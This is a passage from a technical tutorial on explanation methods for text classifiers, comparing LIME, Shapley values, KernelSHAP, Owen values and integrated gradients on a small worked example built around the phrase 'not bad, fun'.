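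For the full text, the linear model predicts −1.25 + 1.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 1.75, whereas the classifier's logit is 3. The linear model is off by exactly 1.25 on each of the eight subsets, too high on some and too low on others. No linear model can do better when the subsets are weighted equally, because the effect of "bad" depends on "not" and a linear model has only one coefficient for each word.

LIME handles overlapping words better than leave-one-out. For "great, superb", LIME with equal weights on all four subsets gives each word a score of +2, while leave-one-out gave each 0. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a similar rule on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. Their classifier returned 1 if the text contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". The review contained all three words, so leave-one-out would have given each a score of 0. Over 100 runs, LIME gave all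 three clearly positive scores, with "food" the highest, and the other words scores near zero. This ranking makes sense because "food" can satisfy the rule alone, while the other two must appear together.

### How the bandwidth can reverse a sign

The equal weights in the example correspond to a very wide bandwidth. As the bandwidth shrinks, copies with only one word missing count far more than copies with two or three missing, and the scores approach those of leave-one-out. The score for "bad" changes from negative to positive at some intermediate bandwidth.

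The scores also depend on how the copies are sampled. If each word drops out independently with probability one half, all eight subsets of the three words are equally likely. The original LIME first draws the number of words to remove, so a third of the copies lose one word, a third lose two and a third lose all three. The full text appears only once, as the first of the 5,000 samples. The table gives the exact scores on the logit scale for both ways of sampling, without the ridge penalty. For LIME's sampling, these are the limits as the number of copies grows.

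| Sampling and bandwidth | not | bad | fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subset once, equal weights | +1.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 |
| Each subset once, default bandwidth | +2.85 | +0.85 | +2.04 |
| Each subset once, bandwidth near zero | +4.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| LIME's sampling, very wide bandwidth | +0.67 | −1.33 | +1.17 |
| LIME's sampling, default bandwidth | +1.93 | −0.07 | +1.12 |

At the default bandwidth, "bad" scores +0.85 with one way of sampling and −0.07 with the other. With LIME's own sampling, the score changes sign at a bandwidth of about 23 in the package's units, just below the default of 25. Lowering the bandwidth slightly would therefore change the word's colour, even with the same classifier and text.

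"Fun" also loses almost half its score under LIME's sampling, although it adds exactly 2 to the logit in every context. Apart from the single full text, "not" and "bad" appear together only in copies that lack "fun". The linear model is therefore fitted to high logits where "fun" is missing, which lowers the word's coefficient. This error occurs mainly because the text is short. Mardaoui and Garreau show that for a rule requiring several words together, the coefficients of all other words shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d when the bandwidth is wide.

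Sign changes also occur with ordinary texts. Mardaoui and Garreau find that the score of the word "came" is negative at bandwidths around ν = 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of LIME for tables, showed that a poorly chosen bandwidth can make important features disappear from the explanation.

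Both signs are correct descriptions of the classifier. A narrow bandwidth shows the word's effect when very little of the text is removed, and a wide one shows its average effect in texts that are missing a great deal. A user who wants to know the effect of deleting one word from this text should use leave-one-out, which measures this directly and has no bandwidth to set. To measure the word's effect across many contexts, the user still has to decide how much weight to give each context. KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, settles this by taking its weights from the theory of Shapley values.

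### What the theory guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that with enough copies, LIME's scores are close to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. They give a formula for these values, which also gives the exact values for LIME's sampling in the table above.

The theorem gives little help in deciding how many copies to make. The number it requires grows with d⁹ and with e^(10/ν²), and at the default bandwidth the second factor alone is about 10^69. But in the experiments, the scores stayed close to the predicted values over 100 runs with 5,000 copies, and they were not visibly less accurate for a text with more distinct words. With only 50 copies, the scores varied wildly.

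The formula also shows that LIME is linear in the classifier, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and its LIME scores are approximately the averages of the trees' scores. Linearity also explains the score for "bad". The classifier's separate term for "bad" contributes −3, and the term for "not" and "bad" together contributes +2.93 to each of these words and −0.88 to "fun". Adding up the terms gives −0.07 for "bad" and 1.12 for "fun".

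For linear classifiers the result is simpler still. Many such classifiers represent a text by TF-IDF values, one for each word. The value is high if the word occurs often in the text (its term frequency) and in few documents of the collection (its inverse document frequency). In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, a word that occurs m times gets

m · (ln((N + 1)/(N_w + 1)) + 1),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and N_w is the number that contain the word. The program then divides all the values by a common factor so that their squares add up to one. In a collection of 999 documents, a word found in all of them gets 1 for each occurrence before this division, and a word found in nine of them gets about 5.6.

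If the classifier multiplies each TF-IDF value by a weight and adds up the results, LIME's score for a word is approximately

1.36 × the classifier's weight × the word's TF-IDF value.

The last two factors are the word's actual contribution to the output, so LIME gets the words' ranking and signs right. The factor of 1.36 arises because the squares of the TF-IDF values must add up to one, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The derivation assumes a very wide bandwidth and a text in which no single word dominates. It also matched the experiments at the default bandwidth, but overestimated the size of the scores at ν = 0.05.

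These results show that LIME works on models that people could already interpret. An explanation method should pass at least this test, since one that failed on a linear classifier would deserve no trust on a neural network. But the scores may describe a neural network less accurately, because its output may not be close to linear even across small variations of a single text.

### Variation from one run to the next

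LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls the method stable if repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal explanations. With text, sampling is the only source of variation because the words themselves are the features. For tables, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies another source, because LIME first sorts numerical values into bins and then must draw new values from within them.

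For the small classifier, with 5,000 copies at the default bandwidth, the score of "bad" has a standard deviation of about 0.055 around its long-run value of −0.07, so it comes out positive in roughly one run in ten. With 500 copies, it would be positive in about one run in three. The score of "not" is +1.93, which is too far from zero for random variation to change its sign. Random variation is a problem mainly for words with scores near zero and for the order of words with similar scores.

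Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation on real classifiers. They explained texts from three datasets using between 1,000 and 7,000 copies, and compared the results with those from the default of 5,000. The explanations were on average 82 and 84 per cent similar on two of the datasets, and 71.5 per cent similar on the third, a set of film reviews. Explanations of longer texts varied more, and those of the film reviews became especially sensitive below 4,000 copies. The comparison does not show how much two runs at 5,000 copies would differ, because it changes the number of copies as well as the random draw. Burger and colleagues also warn that earlier work with 500 copies greatly overestimated the instability.

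*S-LIME* (2021) shows the effect of random sampling alone, though on tabular medical data. LIME selected the five most important features for the same case in 100 runs of 1,000 samples each, and only three features appeared consistently. The paper's method adds samples until a statistical test indicates that the selection is stable. A simpler precaution is to run LIME several times and show only the words whose sign and approximate rank stay the same. Fixing the random seed, which the lime package allows, makes the output repeatable but no more accurate.

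According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular, despite its documented instability, because it is fast and works with any model.

### Checking the fit of the linear model

Even a stable score can mislead if the linear model fits the classifier poorly. The lime package therefore returns, along with the scores, the linear model's prediction for the full text, which a user can compare with the classifier's output. It also returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit.

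For "not bad, fun" with equal weights, R² is 0.51, so the linear model misses about half of the variation. With LIME's own sampling and the default bandwidth, R² is 0.46, and the linear model predicts 1.33 for the full text instead of 3. Both checks show that single-word scores leave out something important, but not that the missing part is an interaction between "not" and "bad".

ELI5's *TextExplainer* tests the fit on new altered copies that it did not use for fitting. It reports how often the surrogate and the classifier choose the same class, with more weight on copies close to the original text. It also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and equals 0 for a perfect match. The tutorial applies these checks to a post about kidney stones and several classifiers:

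| Classifier | Agreement on the class | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup classifier based on words and word pairs | 0.986 | 0.020 |
| Artificial rule that uses the length of the text | 0.791 | 0.331 |
| Newsgroup classifier based on strings of 4 or 5 characters | 0.924 | 0.020 |

The artificial rule assigns a text to medicine if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. ELI5 correctly highlighted "medication", which looked reasonable, but word scores cannot show whether the length is odd. The surrogate's poor fit revealed that the explanation was incomplete. When the tutorial's author added features for odd and even length to the surrogate, agreement rose to 1.0 and the divergence fell to 0.025.

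The character-based classifier is more worrying because its divergence is as low as the first classifier's, even though the explanation uses the wrong units. ELI5 had removed only whole words, so none of the test copies contained partly deleted words that could have exposed the mismatch. Removing single characters instead showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered. This method needed 50,000 copies to reach an agreement of 0.86, and explaining this one post took longer than training the classifier.

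A good fit can also mean that the test was too easy. In another trial, ELI5 changed at most three characters in each copy, and agreement rose to 0.999 while the divergence was 0.71. Almost every copy still belonged to medicine, so the surrogate could choose the right class without learning how the probabilities change. A very narrow bandwidth can similarly inflate R². When the bandwidth for "not bad, fun" is close to zero, the linear model fits the full text and the three copies with one word missing exactly. The other copies have almost no weight, so R² approaches 1, even though the linear model gives "fun" alone a logit of −3 and the classifier gives it 2.

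## Averaging over sets of words with Shapley values

Leave-one-out and LIME rate "bad" differently because they test it alongside different sets of words. The Shapley value gives each set a weight fixed in advance. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. In sentence highlighting, the players are the words and the proceeds are the target score.

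The calculation starts from the value of a set of words, v(S). This is the target score when only the words in S are present and a removal rule has dealt with the rest. If the rule is deletion, the values for "not bad, fun" are the eight logits listed at the start, from 0 for the empty text to 3 for the full one. The Shapley value of word i in a text of n words is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

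where the sum runs over all the sets S that do not contain i. The last bracket is the effect of adding the word to S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the words of S come before i. In other words, the formula starts from an empty text, adds the words one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each word makes when its turn comes. (The order is only the order of switching words on. The words keep their places in the sentence.)

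Four sets can precede "bad". It changes the logit by −3 when added to nothing (weight 1/3) or to "fun" (1/6), and by +2 when added to "not" (1/6) or to "not" and "fun" (1/3). The weighted sum is −0.5. The six possible orders give the same result:

| Orders | not | bad | fun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three orders with "not" before "bad" | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Three orders with "bad" before "not" | +4 | −3 | +2 |
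| Average, the Shapley value | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2 |

The scores sum to 3, the logit of the full text. However, "bad" never changes the logit by −0.5. Depending on the order, it either lowers the logit a lot or clearly raises it, but a reader who sees a pale negative colour would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

The result is more satisfying for overlapping words. In "great, superb", where either word alone gives the full logit of 4, whichever word comes first gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores +2, whereas leave-one-out gave both 0.

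### What singles out these weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using Shapley values in explanations. They consider all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each feature present, a form that LIME and several other methods share. They show that, among these explanations, only the Shapley values have all three of the properties they define.

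Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires features absent from the input to score 0. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a word's effect increases or stays the same in every context, the word's score does not fall. Suppose the interaction in the small classifier rose from 5 to 7. "Bad" would still lower the logit by 3 without "not", but would raise the logit by 4 instead of 2 with "not". Its Shapley value would rise from −0.5 to +0.5, which satisfies consistency.

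Leave-one-out lacks local accuracy, since its scores for "not bad, fun" add up to 8. LIME can lack it too. In the previous section, for example, the linear model predicted 1.33 for a text whose logit is 3. Lundberg and Lee trace this to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

Additivity guarantees only that the scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full text and the empty one, so their sum depends on what the classifier does with an empty text. SHAP's *text plot*, a tutorial for the software library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, explains a film review with a logit of 3.63. When the program masks every word, the logit is −2.17, so the scores sum to 5.80, the difference between the two logits.

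The scores also don't predict what happens when someone edits the text. "Bad" has a score of −0.5, so subtracting its score from the full text's logit of 3 suggests that deleting the word would raise the logit to 3.5, but deleting it actually lowers the logit to 1. The scores of "bad" and "fun" sum to 1.5, while the classifier gives those two words a logit of −1. Shapley values guarantee only the total over the whole text, and many other sets of scores have the same total, including +1 for every word.

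In game theory, additivity also means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. This makes the small classifier easy to explain by hand. The −1 goes to "not", the −3 to "bad" and the 2 to "fun", while "not" and "bad" each get 2.5 from the 5. Shapley values always divide a term that requires k words together equally among those words. LIME with equal weights on all subsets gave the same three scores, but only because no more than two words interact here. If three words had to be present together to add 12 to the logit, each would get a Shapley value of 4 and an equal-weight LIME score of 3. Integrated gradients, covered in the next section, also gives the same scores for "not bad, fun".

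None of these properties concerns what people would highlight. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, scored the words of prompts for classifiers that detect unsafe requests, then compared the scores with the words GPT-4o-mini had marked as the reason for each label. Shapley-based scores matched the marked words better than LIME's did in 16 of 18 comparisons. For the larger classifier trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the F1 score (a measure of overlap, here out of 100) was 45.9 for Shapley-based scores and 31.7 for LIME. A network trained to mark words reached 79.6, but it had the advantage of learning from labels made in the same way. The comparison also measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

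### Sampling orders and KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the value of every set of words, and n words have 2^n sets. A text of 3 words takes 8 queries, 20 words about a million, and 30 words about a billion. Programs therefore have to estimate Shapley values for all but very short texts.

The oldest shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Each order takes n − 1 queries, plus two shared queries for the full and empty texts, so 25 orders of a 100-word text take 2,477. The estimates vary from run to run, and this sampling error is largest for the words that interact most. For the small classifier, each order gives "bad" either −3 or +2, and the average comes out positive in about one run in nine with 25 random orders and about one in fifty with 100. "Fun" always gets exactly +2 because its effect is the same in every order.

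KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, keeps LIME's linear regression but changes the weights. It drops the penalty on large coefficients and gives each set of words the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

For the empty set and the full text, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. The linear model must therefore match the classifier exactly on both, which guarantees local accuracy. In practice, the program enforces these two conditions as constraints on the regression. For "not bad, fun", each of the other six sets has a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns +1.5, −0.5 and +2.

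In longer texts the weights are very uneven. With 15 words, a set of one word has the same weight as a set of 14, and about 1,700 times the weight of a set of seven. There are 6,435 sets of seven words, so together they still have a quarter of the total weight of the single words. LIME's weights, in contrast, fall steadily as more words are removed. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly full texts because the effect of adding or removing a single word is clearest there.

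The regression yields the exact Shapley values if it includes every set. With only a sample of the sets, it estimates them, usually more accurately than sampling orders does with the same number of queries, because each query helps determine every word's score. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with sampled orders on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 out of 100. Regression, with a penalty on the coefficients, was much more accurate on both. For small or nearly linear models, sampling orders already worked well.

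Long inputs remain a problem with either shortcut. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) studied classifiers for Yelp reviews and sentence pairs, and found that word rankings became less stable as the input grew longer. To address this, Yang trained another model to predict the Shapley values directly. This model learned efficiently even from a tenth of the training data. Its scores were more faithful than those of KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those of methods that need more computation.

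### Grouping neighbouring words in a tree

The SHAP library reduces the number of sets by grouping the words. Its text explainer arranges the tokens in a tree, where neighbouring tokens form small groups, small groups form larger ones, and the root is the whole text. SHAP's documentation calls the resulting scores Owen values, a term from game theory. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines an Owen value as an average over only those orders in which the members of each group are consecutive. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes two nested games, an outer one in which whole groups join or stay away and an inner one in which the members of one group join one at a time.

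Suppose the tree for "not bad, fun" first separates "not bad" from "fun" and then splits "not bad". The calculation goes as follows:

1. The program queries the empty text and the full text and gets 0 and 3, so the tree has 3 to divide.
2. It queries the two branches separately. "Not bad" gives 1 and "fun" gives 2.
3. "Not bad" adds 1 to the empty text and 1 to "fun", so the group scores +1. "Fun" adds 2 in both cases and scores +2.
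4. The program splits "not bad" once without "fun" and once with it. In both contexts "not" adds −1 if it comes first and +4 if it comes after "bad", which averages +1.5. "Bad" adds −3 or +2, which averages −0.5.

The word scores inside the group add up to the group's own +1. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the Owen values in a group always sum to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. A reader can therefore break a phrase's score down into word scores without changing the total, which leave-one-out scores do not allow.

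The Owen values equal the ordinary Shapley values here, again because the words interact only in pairs. When more than two words interact, the Owen values also depend on the shape of the tree. Suppose a classifier has a logit of 4 if a text contains "great", "superb" or "brilliant", and 0 otherwise. For a text with all three, ordinary Shapley values give each word 1.33. If the tree groups "great" with "superb", that pair and "brilliant" get 2 each, and the pair's 2 is split equally, so "great" and "superb" get 1 each. "Brilliant" then looks twice as important as either of the other words because of how the tree groups them, even though all three have the same effect on the logit.

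In return, the number of queries falls sharply. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same calculation to images, shows that each extra level of a balanced tree multiplies the number of queries by about four, so a tree with d levels takes on the order of 4^d queries. Such a tree has 2^d words, which means the number of queries grows with the square of the number of words, as the library's documentation also states. A text of 128 words takes about 10,900 queries, whereas querying every subset would take about 3.4 × 10^38.

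That is still too many for most purposes, so the explainer limits the number of queries, to 500 by default in an older copy of SHAP's code. It splits the groups with the largest effects first and leaves the others whole. This rule can miss a group whose words have effects that cancel out. If the interaction between "not" and "bad" were 4 instead of 5, the phrase would add 0 in every context, and the explainer would put off splitting it even though both words have large effects.

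The program measures the score of an unsplit group only as a whole. If the budget for "not bad, fun" had run out after the two branches, the program would have a joint score of +1 for "not bad" but no score for either word. The library's plot shows such a group as a single block. When a user summarises the scores by token, however, the library divides the group's score equally, so "bad" would get +0.5. The sign would be wrong, and the user couldn't tell from the number that it came from a division. In the film review from the SHAP tutorial, the sentence "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either" is one block of 13 tokens with a score of 0.977. Dividing it gives "crap" and the commas 0.075 each.

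The tree should therefore follow the text's phrases as closely as possible. Rashid and colleagues make the same point about images, where trees that follow object outlines find the relevant regions with fewer splits than regular grids. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) groups text segments with a parser before applying the library, but it explains the score of a reward model, which rates generated answers, rather than a classifier's output.

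### Fixed replacements and conditional expectations

Lundberg and Lee's theorem gives a unique set of scores only once v(S) is defined. Sarpong and Commey say this definition is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods, and they distinguish three versions. The single-reference version replaces the words outside S with something fixed, such as a mask token. The marginal version averages the output over replacements drawn from the data without regard to the words in S. The conditional version averages the output over texts that contain the words in S, so those words influence what fills the gaps.

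An invented collection of texts shows how much this matters. Half of the texts contain "not bad", and neither word ever occurs without the other. Half contain "fun", independently of whether they contain "not bad". The classifier and the text are the same as before.

| Value of a set | not | bad | fun | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed replacement (deletion) | +1.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 | 3.0 |
| Marginal average | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.00 | 1.5 |
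| Conditional average | +0.25 | +0.25 | +1.00 | 1.5 |

The sums in the last two rows are smaller because they are measured against the average text, which has a logit of 1.5, instead of an empty one. The sign of "bad" changes in the last row because every text in this collection that contains "bad" also contains "not", and the two together are mild praise. Whichever word comes first therefore adds 0.5, and the other adds nothing because its presence was already certain.

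The conditional version can give credit to words that the classifier doesn't use. If "really" always accompanied "fun", the two words would share the credit for "fun", even if "really" had no effect on the classifier's output. A fixed replacement is therefore better for a developer who wants to know which words the classifier uses.

The name "SHAP" does not make this choice clear. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but because it is hard to compute, they assume first that the features are independent and then that the model is linear, which leaves a fixed replacement. SHAP's text tool also uses a fixed replacement, according to its documentation. It inserts the tokenizer's mask token, or "..." if there is none, instead of averaging over alternatives, and it can collapse a run of missing tokens into a single mask. A highlight labelled "SHAP" therefore normally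 shows the effects of masking, not the conditional scores in the original definition.

### Scores for pairs and spans

An explanation can also report the interaction directly. The interaction of two words in a given context is the value with both, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither:

I = v(both) − v(only "not") − v(only "bad") + v(neither).

With "fun" present, this is 3 − 1 − (−1) + 2 = 5, and without "fun" it is 1 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 5. The same formula gives −4 for "great" and "superb". The interaction is positive when the pair raises the score by more than its words would separately, and negative when the pair raises it by less, often because the words repeat each other. In longer texts the interaction may depend on the other words, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over all contexts, with weights much like those for single words.

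Pair scores are especially useful when a classifier compares two texts. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. A word-level highlight might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but it cannot show that "Rodney" in the claim matters because the same name occurs in the evidence. What Sun calls token interactive explanations replace the list of scores with a matrix of scores for every pair of tokens, and span interactive explanations do the same for longer pieces of text. A text of 200 words has 19,900 pairs, too many to display or to measure one by one.

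For long texts, the tree offers a cheaper route. The SHAP library can test each split in one context only, with the rest of the text either always present or always removed. Each split then takes two queries and happens once, so 128 words need 254 queries after the full and empty texts, compared with about 10,900 for the complete calculation. Whatever the parts of a group do not account for stays with the group as a separate number. For "not bad, fun" the results are:

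| Rest of the text | not | bad | "not bad" as a pair | fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | −1 | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Present | +4 | +2 | −5 | +2 |

Each row sums to 3. The upper row reproduces the four terms of the classifier exactly. The lower row starts from the leave-one-out scores, which count the interaction twice, and the −5 corrects for that. The negative sign therefore does not mean that the phrase is unfavourable. In both rows, adding half of the pair's number to each word's number again gives +1.5 and −0.5.

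SHAP's plotting function uses these leftover numbers to merge words into blocks. According to its documentation, it merges a group if the effects of the parts are smaller than a set fraction of the interaction, 1 per cent by default. "Great, superb" meets this condition when the rest of the text stays present, because each word scores 0 and the pair scores +4, so the plot would show one block worth +4. "Not bad" does not meet it, because 4 and 2 are far more than 1 per cent of 5. The default plot would colour "not" and "bad" separately, and the reader would not see the interaction.

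The tree also limits which interactions the method can locate. If "not" is at the beginning of a long review and the word it modifies is at the end, their interaction appears only where the tree joins the two halves of the review. The method can then show that the halves interact, but not which words cause the interaction.

Any method that gives one number per word must lose some information. Once the empty text is set to 0, a classifier's logits for the remaining subsets of three words are seven independent numbers, and a highlight has only three. For example, another classifier could have the logit 1.5·not − 0.5·bad + 2·fun, with no interaction. Its logit for "not bad, fun" is also 3, and its Shapley values are also +1.5, −0.5 and +2, so the two highlights would be identical. Yet deleting "bad" raises its logit to 3.5 and lowers the original classifier's to 1. One extra number, the interaction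 of "not" and "bad", would distinguish the classifiers, because it is 5 in the original and 0 in the other.

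## Scores from gradients, propagation and attention

Computing Shapley values requires querying the classifier on many altered texts. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can avoid most of these queries by using backpropagation, which computes derivatives during training. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the target score with respect to every word, however long the text is, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate query for each word.

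### Reducing an embedding to one number

A network looks up each word's embedding e, which has 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, so the gradient g for that word also has 768 components. A highlight needs one score per word, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual ways to compute it. The last column shows the score each one gives for an invented word with embedding (2, −1) and gradient (1, 3).

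| Score | Formula | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Sum of the absolute values of g | Lost | 4 |
| L2 norm | Square root of the sum of the squares of g | Lost | 3.16 |
| Mean | Average of the components of g | Kept, but arbitrary | +2 |
| Gradient times input | g · e, the sum of the products g_k e_k | Kept | −1 |

The dot product in the last row, g · e, is the derivative of the target score with respect to t, a factor that scales the word's whole vector. At t = 1 the vector is the actual word's, and at t = 0 it is all zeros. A negative value means that scaling the word's vector up slightly would lower the score.

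The sign of the mean has no such meaning. Suppose we reverse the sign of the second number in every embedding and adjust the next layer's weights to match. The classifier behaves exactly as before, but this word now has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −3). The mean changes from +2 to −1, while the other three scores stay the same.

The L2 norm of the gradient measures how fast the target score changes when the vector moves in the steepest direction. That direction need not lead towards another word or towards the word's absence, so the norm describes sensitivity rather than contribution. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm because a word's score is then the sum of its tokens' scores. With the plain L2 norm, two tokens that score 3 and 4 form a word that scores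 5.

These choices can change a highlight completely. When Bastings and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's prediction for a film review, the token "eastwood" scored highest under the L2 norm and lowest under gradient times input. The method names in software do not always make clear which choice was made. *Interpreto* multiplies gradients by the input by default, even for methods such as saliency that originally used the gradient alone.

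### Gradients on the small classifier

The small classifier's table covers only words that are present or absent. To take derivatives, let n, b and f be numbers between 0 and 1 that say how strongly "not", "bad" and "fun" are present, and write the interaction as a product:

z = −n − 3b + 5nb + 2f.

The derivatives are −1 + 5b for "not", −3 + 5n for "bad" and 2 for "fun". For the full text, where all three words equal 1, gradient times input gives +4, +2 and +2. The norms are the same because all the derivatives are positive. For the shorter text "bad, fun", gradient times input gives −3 and +2, but the norms are 3 and 2. An unsigned highlight would therefore mark "bad" more strongly than "fun" without showing that "bad" counts against the class.

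The scores for the full text equal those of leave-one-out because this logit is a straight line in each word taken separately. In a real network the line usually curves, and the derivative reliably predicts only small changes. The classifier for "great, superb" shows the worst case if a network computes its logit as

z = 4 − 4·ReLU(1 − great − superb),

where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. With both words present, the expression in the brackets is −1 and the ReLU is flat, so both gradients are 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of the same shape to argue that gradients alone are inadequate. They require an input to get a non-zero score whenever it is the only difference between two inputs with different outputs.

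With two classes, explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies every score from a single gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.045 for the full text, so the ranking stays the same. Noise is a more serious problem, because a tiny change in the embeddings can change the gradient a great deal. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the input with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model if the gradients keep their signs, but not if a program takes absolute values before averaging.

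### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x' to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of component i as

(x_i − x'_i) · ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the target score and α runs from 0 to 1. For text, the program adds up the scores of all the components of a word's embedding.

For "not bad, fun" with a baseline of zero, all three words increase together, so n = b = f = α. The derivative for "bad" is then −3 + 5α, which is negative until α reaches 0.6 and positive afterwards, with an average of −0.5. The derivative for "not" averages +1.5, and the derivative for "fun" is always +2. For "great, superb", the gradient for each word is 4 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half, so each word scores +2.

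The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This holds because, by the chain rule, the slope of the target score at each point of the path is the sum of the words' separate contributions, and adding up the slope from start to end gives the total change.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Bastings and colleagues average the gradients at the points 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. For the small classifier this gives:

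| Steps m | not | bad | fun | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.000 | +2.000 | +2.000 | 8.000 |
| 2 | +2.750 | +0.750 | +2.000 | 5.500 |
| 10 | +1.750 | −0.250 | +2.000 | 3.500 |
| 100 | +1.525 | −0.475 | +2.000 | 3.050 |
| Exact integral | +1.500 | −0.500 | +2.000 | 3.000 |

A single step is the same as gradient times input. The gap between the sum and the true difference of 3 is the approximation error, so a user can add steps until the gap is small. Taking the midpoint of each step instead of its end would give the exact values here with one step. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 gradient computations. Bastings and colleagues found that raising the number from 100 to 1,000 rarely mattered.

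Changing the target from the logit to the probability multiplies all the scores from a single gradient by the same factor, but it changes the relative sizes of integrated gradients scores. On the probability scale the scores are +0.23, −0.18 and +0.41, which add up, allowing for rounding, to 0.45, the rise from 0.50 to 0.95. The score for "bad" is now four fifths of the score for "not" in size, compared with a third on the logit scale, because by the time "bad" starts to help, the probability is already high and responds less to further evidence.

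The straight line is one of many possible paths. A path that switches on "not", then "bad", then "fun" would give them scores of −1, +2 and +2. This is one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over. The scores add up to the same total on every path, but each path divides that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can satisfy the same requirements.

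Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on "not bad, fun" but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose baselines are both 0 and whose actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input credit for the whole output, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

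### Baselines and vectors between words

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros as the baseline for text and advise developers to check that the model's output for this baseline is close to zero. With two classes, this advice suits the logit, since the neutral probability of one half corresponds to a logit of zero.

The mask token, the unknown token, the padding token and the average embedding can also serve as the baseline. Bastings and colleagues inserted an artificial word that determined the label, checked that BERT had learned to rely on it, and recorded how often integrated gradients ranked it first. On short film reviews, padding was the best baseline at 79 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for mask tokens and 29 per cent for zeros. On longer reviews, padding was the worst at 28 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for mask tokens and 59 per cent for zeros.

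The small classifier shows how a baseline can reverse a sign. Suppose the mask token's vector lay halfway between absence and presence for all three words. The baseline's logit would be 0.25, and the scores would be +1.375, +0.375 and +1, so "bad" would count in favour of the class. This happens because the path would skip the first half, where "bad" lowers the logit most. Using the unknown token as the baseline can also hide a word outside the vocabulary, which has the same embedding as the baseline and so scores exactly 0, however the classifier uses it.

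GradientSHAP, which Sarpong and Commey also describe, averages the results over many baselines drawn from the data. The scores therefore don't depend on one arbitrary vector, but they add up to the difference from the data's average output, which is harder to picture than an empty text.

Whatever the baseline, nearly every point on the path corresponds to no word. The vector 0.4 × "bad" is not in the vocabulary, and training taught the network nothing directly about how to treat it. Suppose another network used 5nb² for the interaction instead of 5nb. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, it would give the same logit for each of the eight subsets of words. The scores differ nonetheless:

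| Method | not, bad, fun with 5nb | not, bad, fun with 5nb² |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +4, +2, +2 | +4, +2, +2 |
| Shapley value | +1.5, −0.5, +2 | +1.5, −0.5, +2 |
| Gradient times input | +4, +2, +2 | +4, +7, +2 |
| Integrated gradients | +1.5, −0.5, +2 | +0.67, +0.33, +2 |

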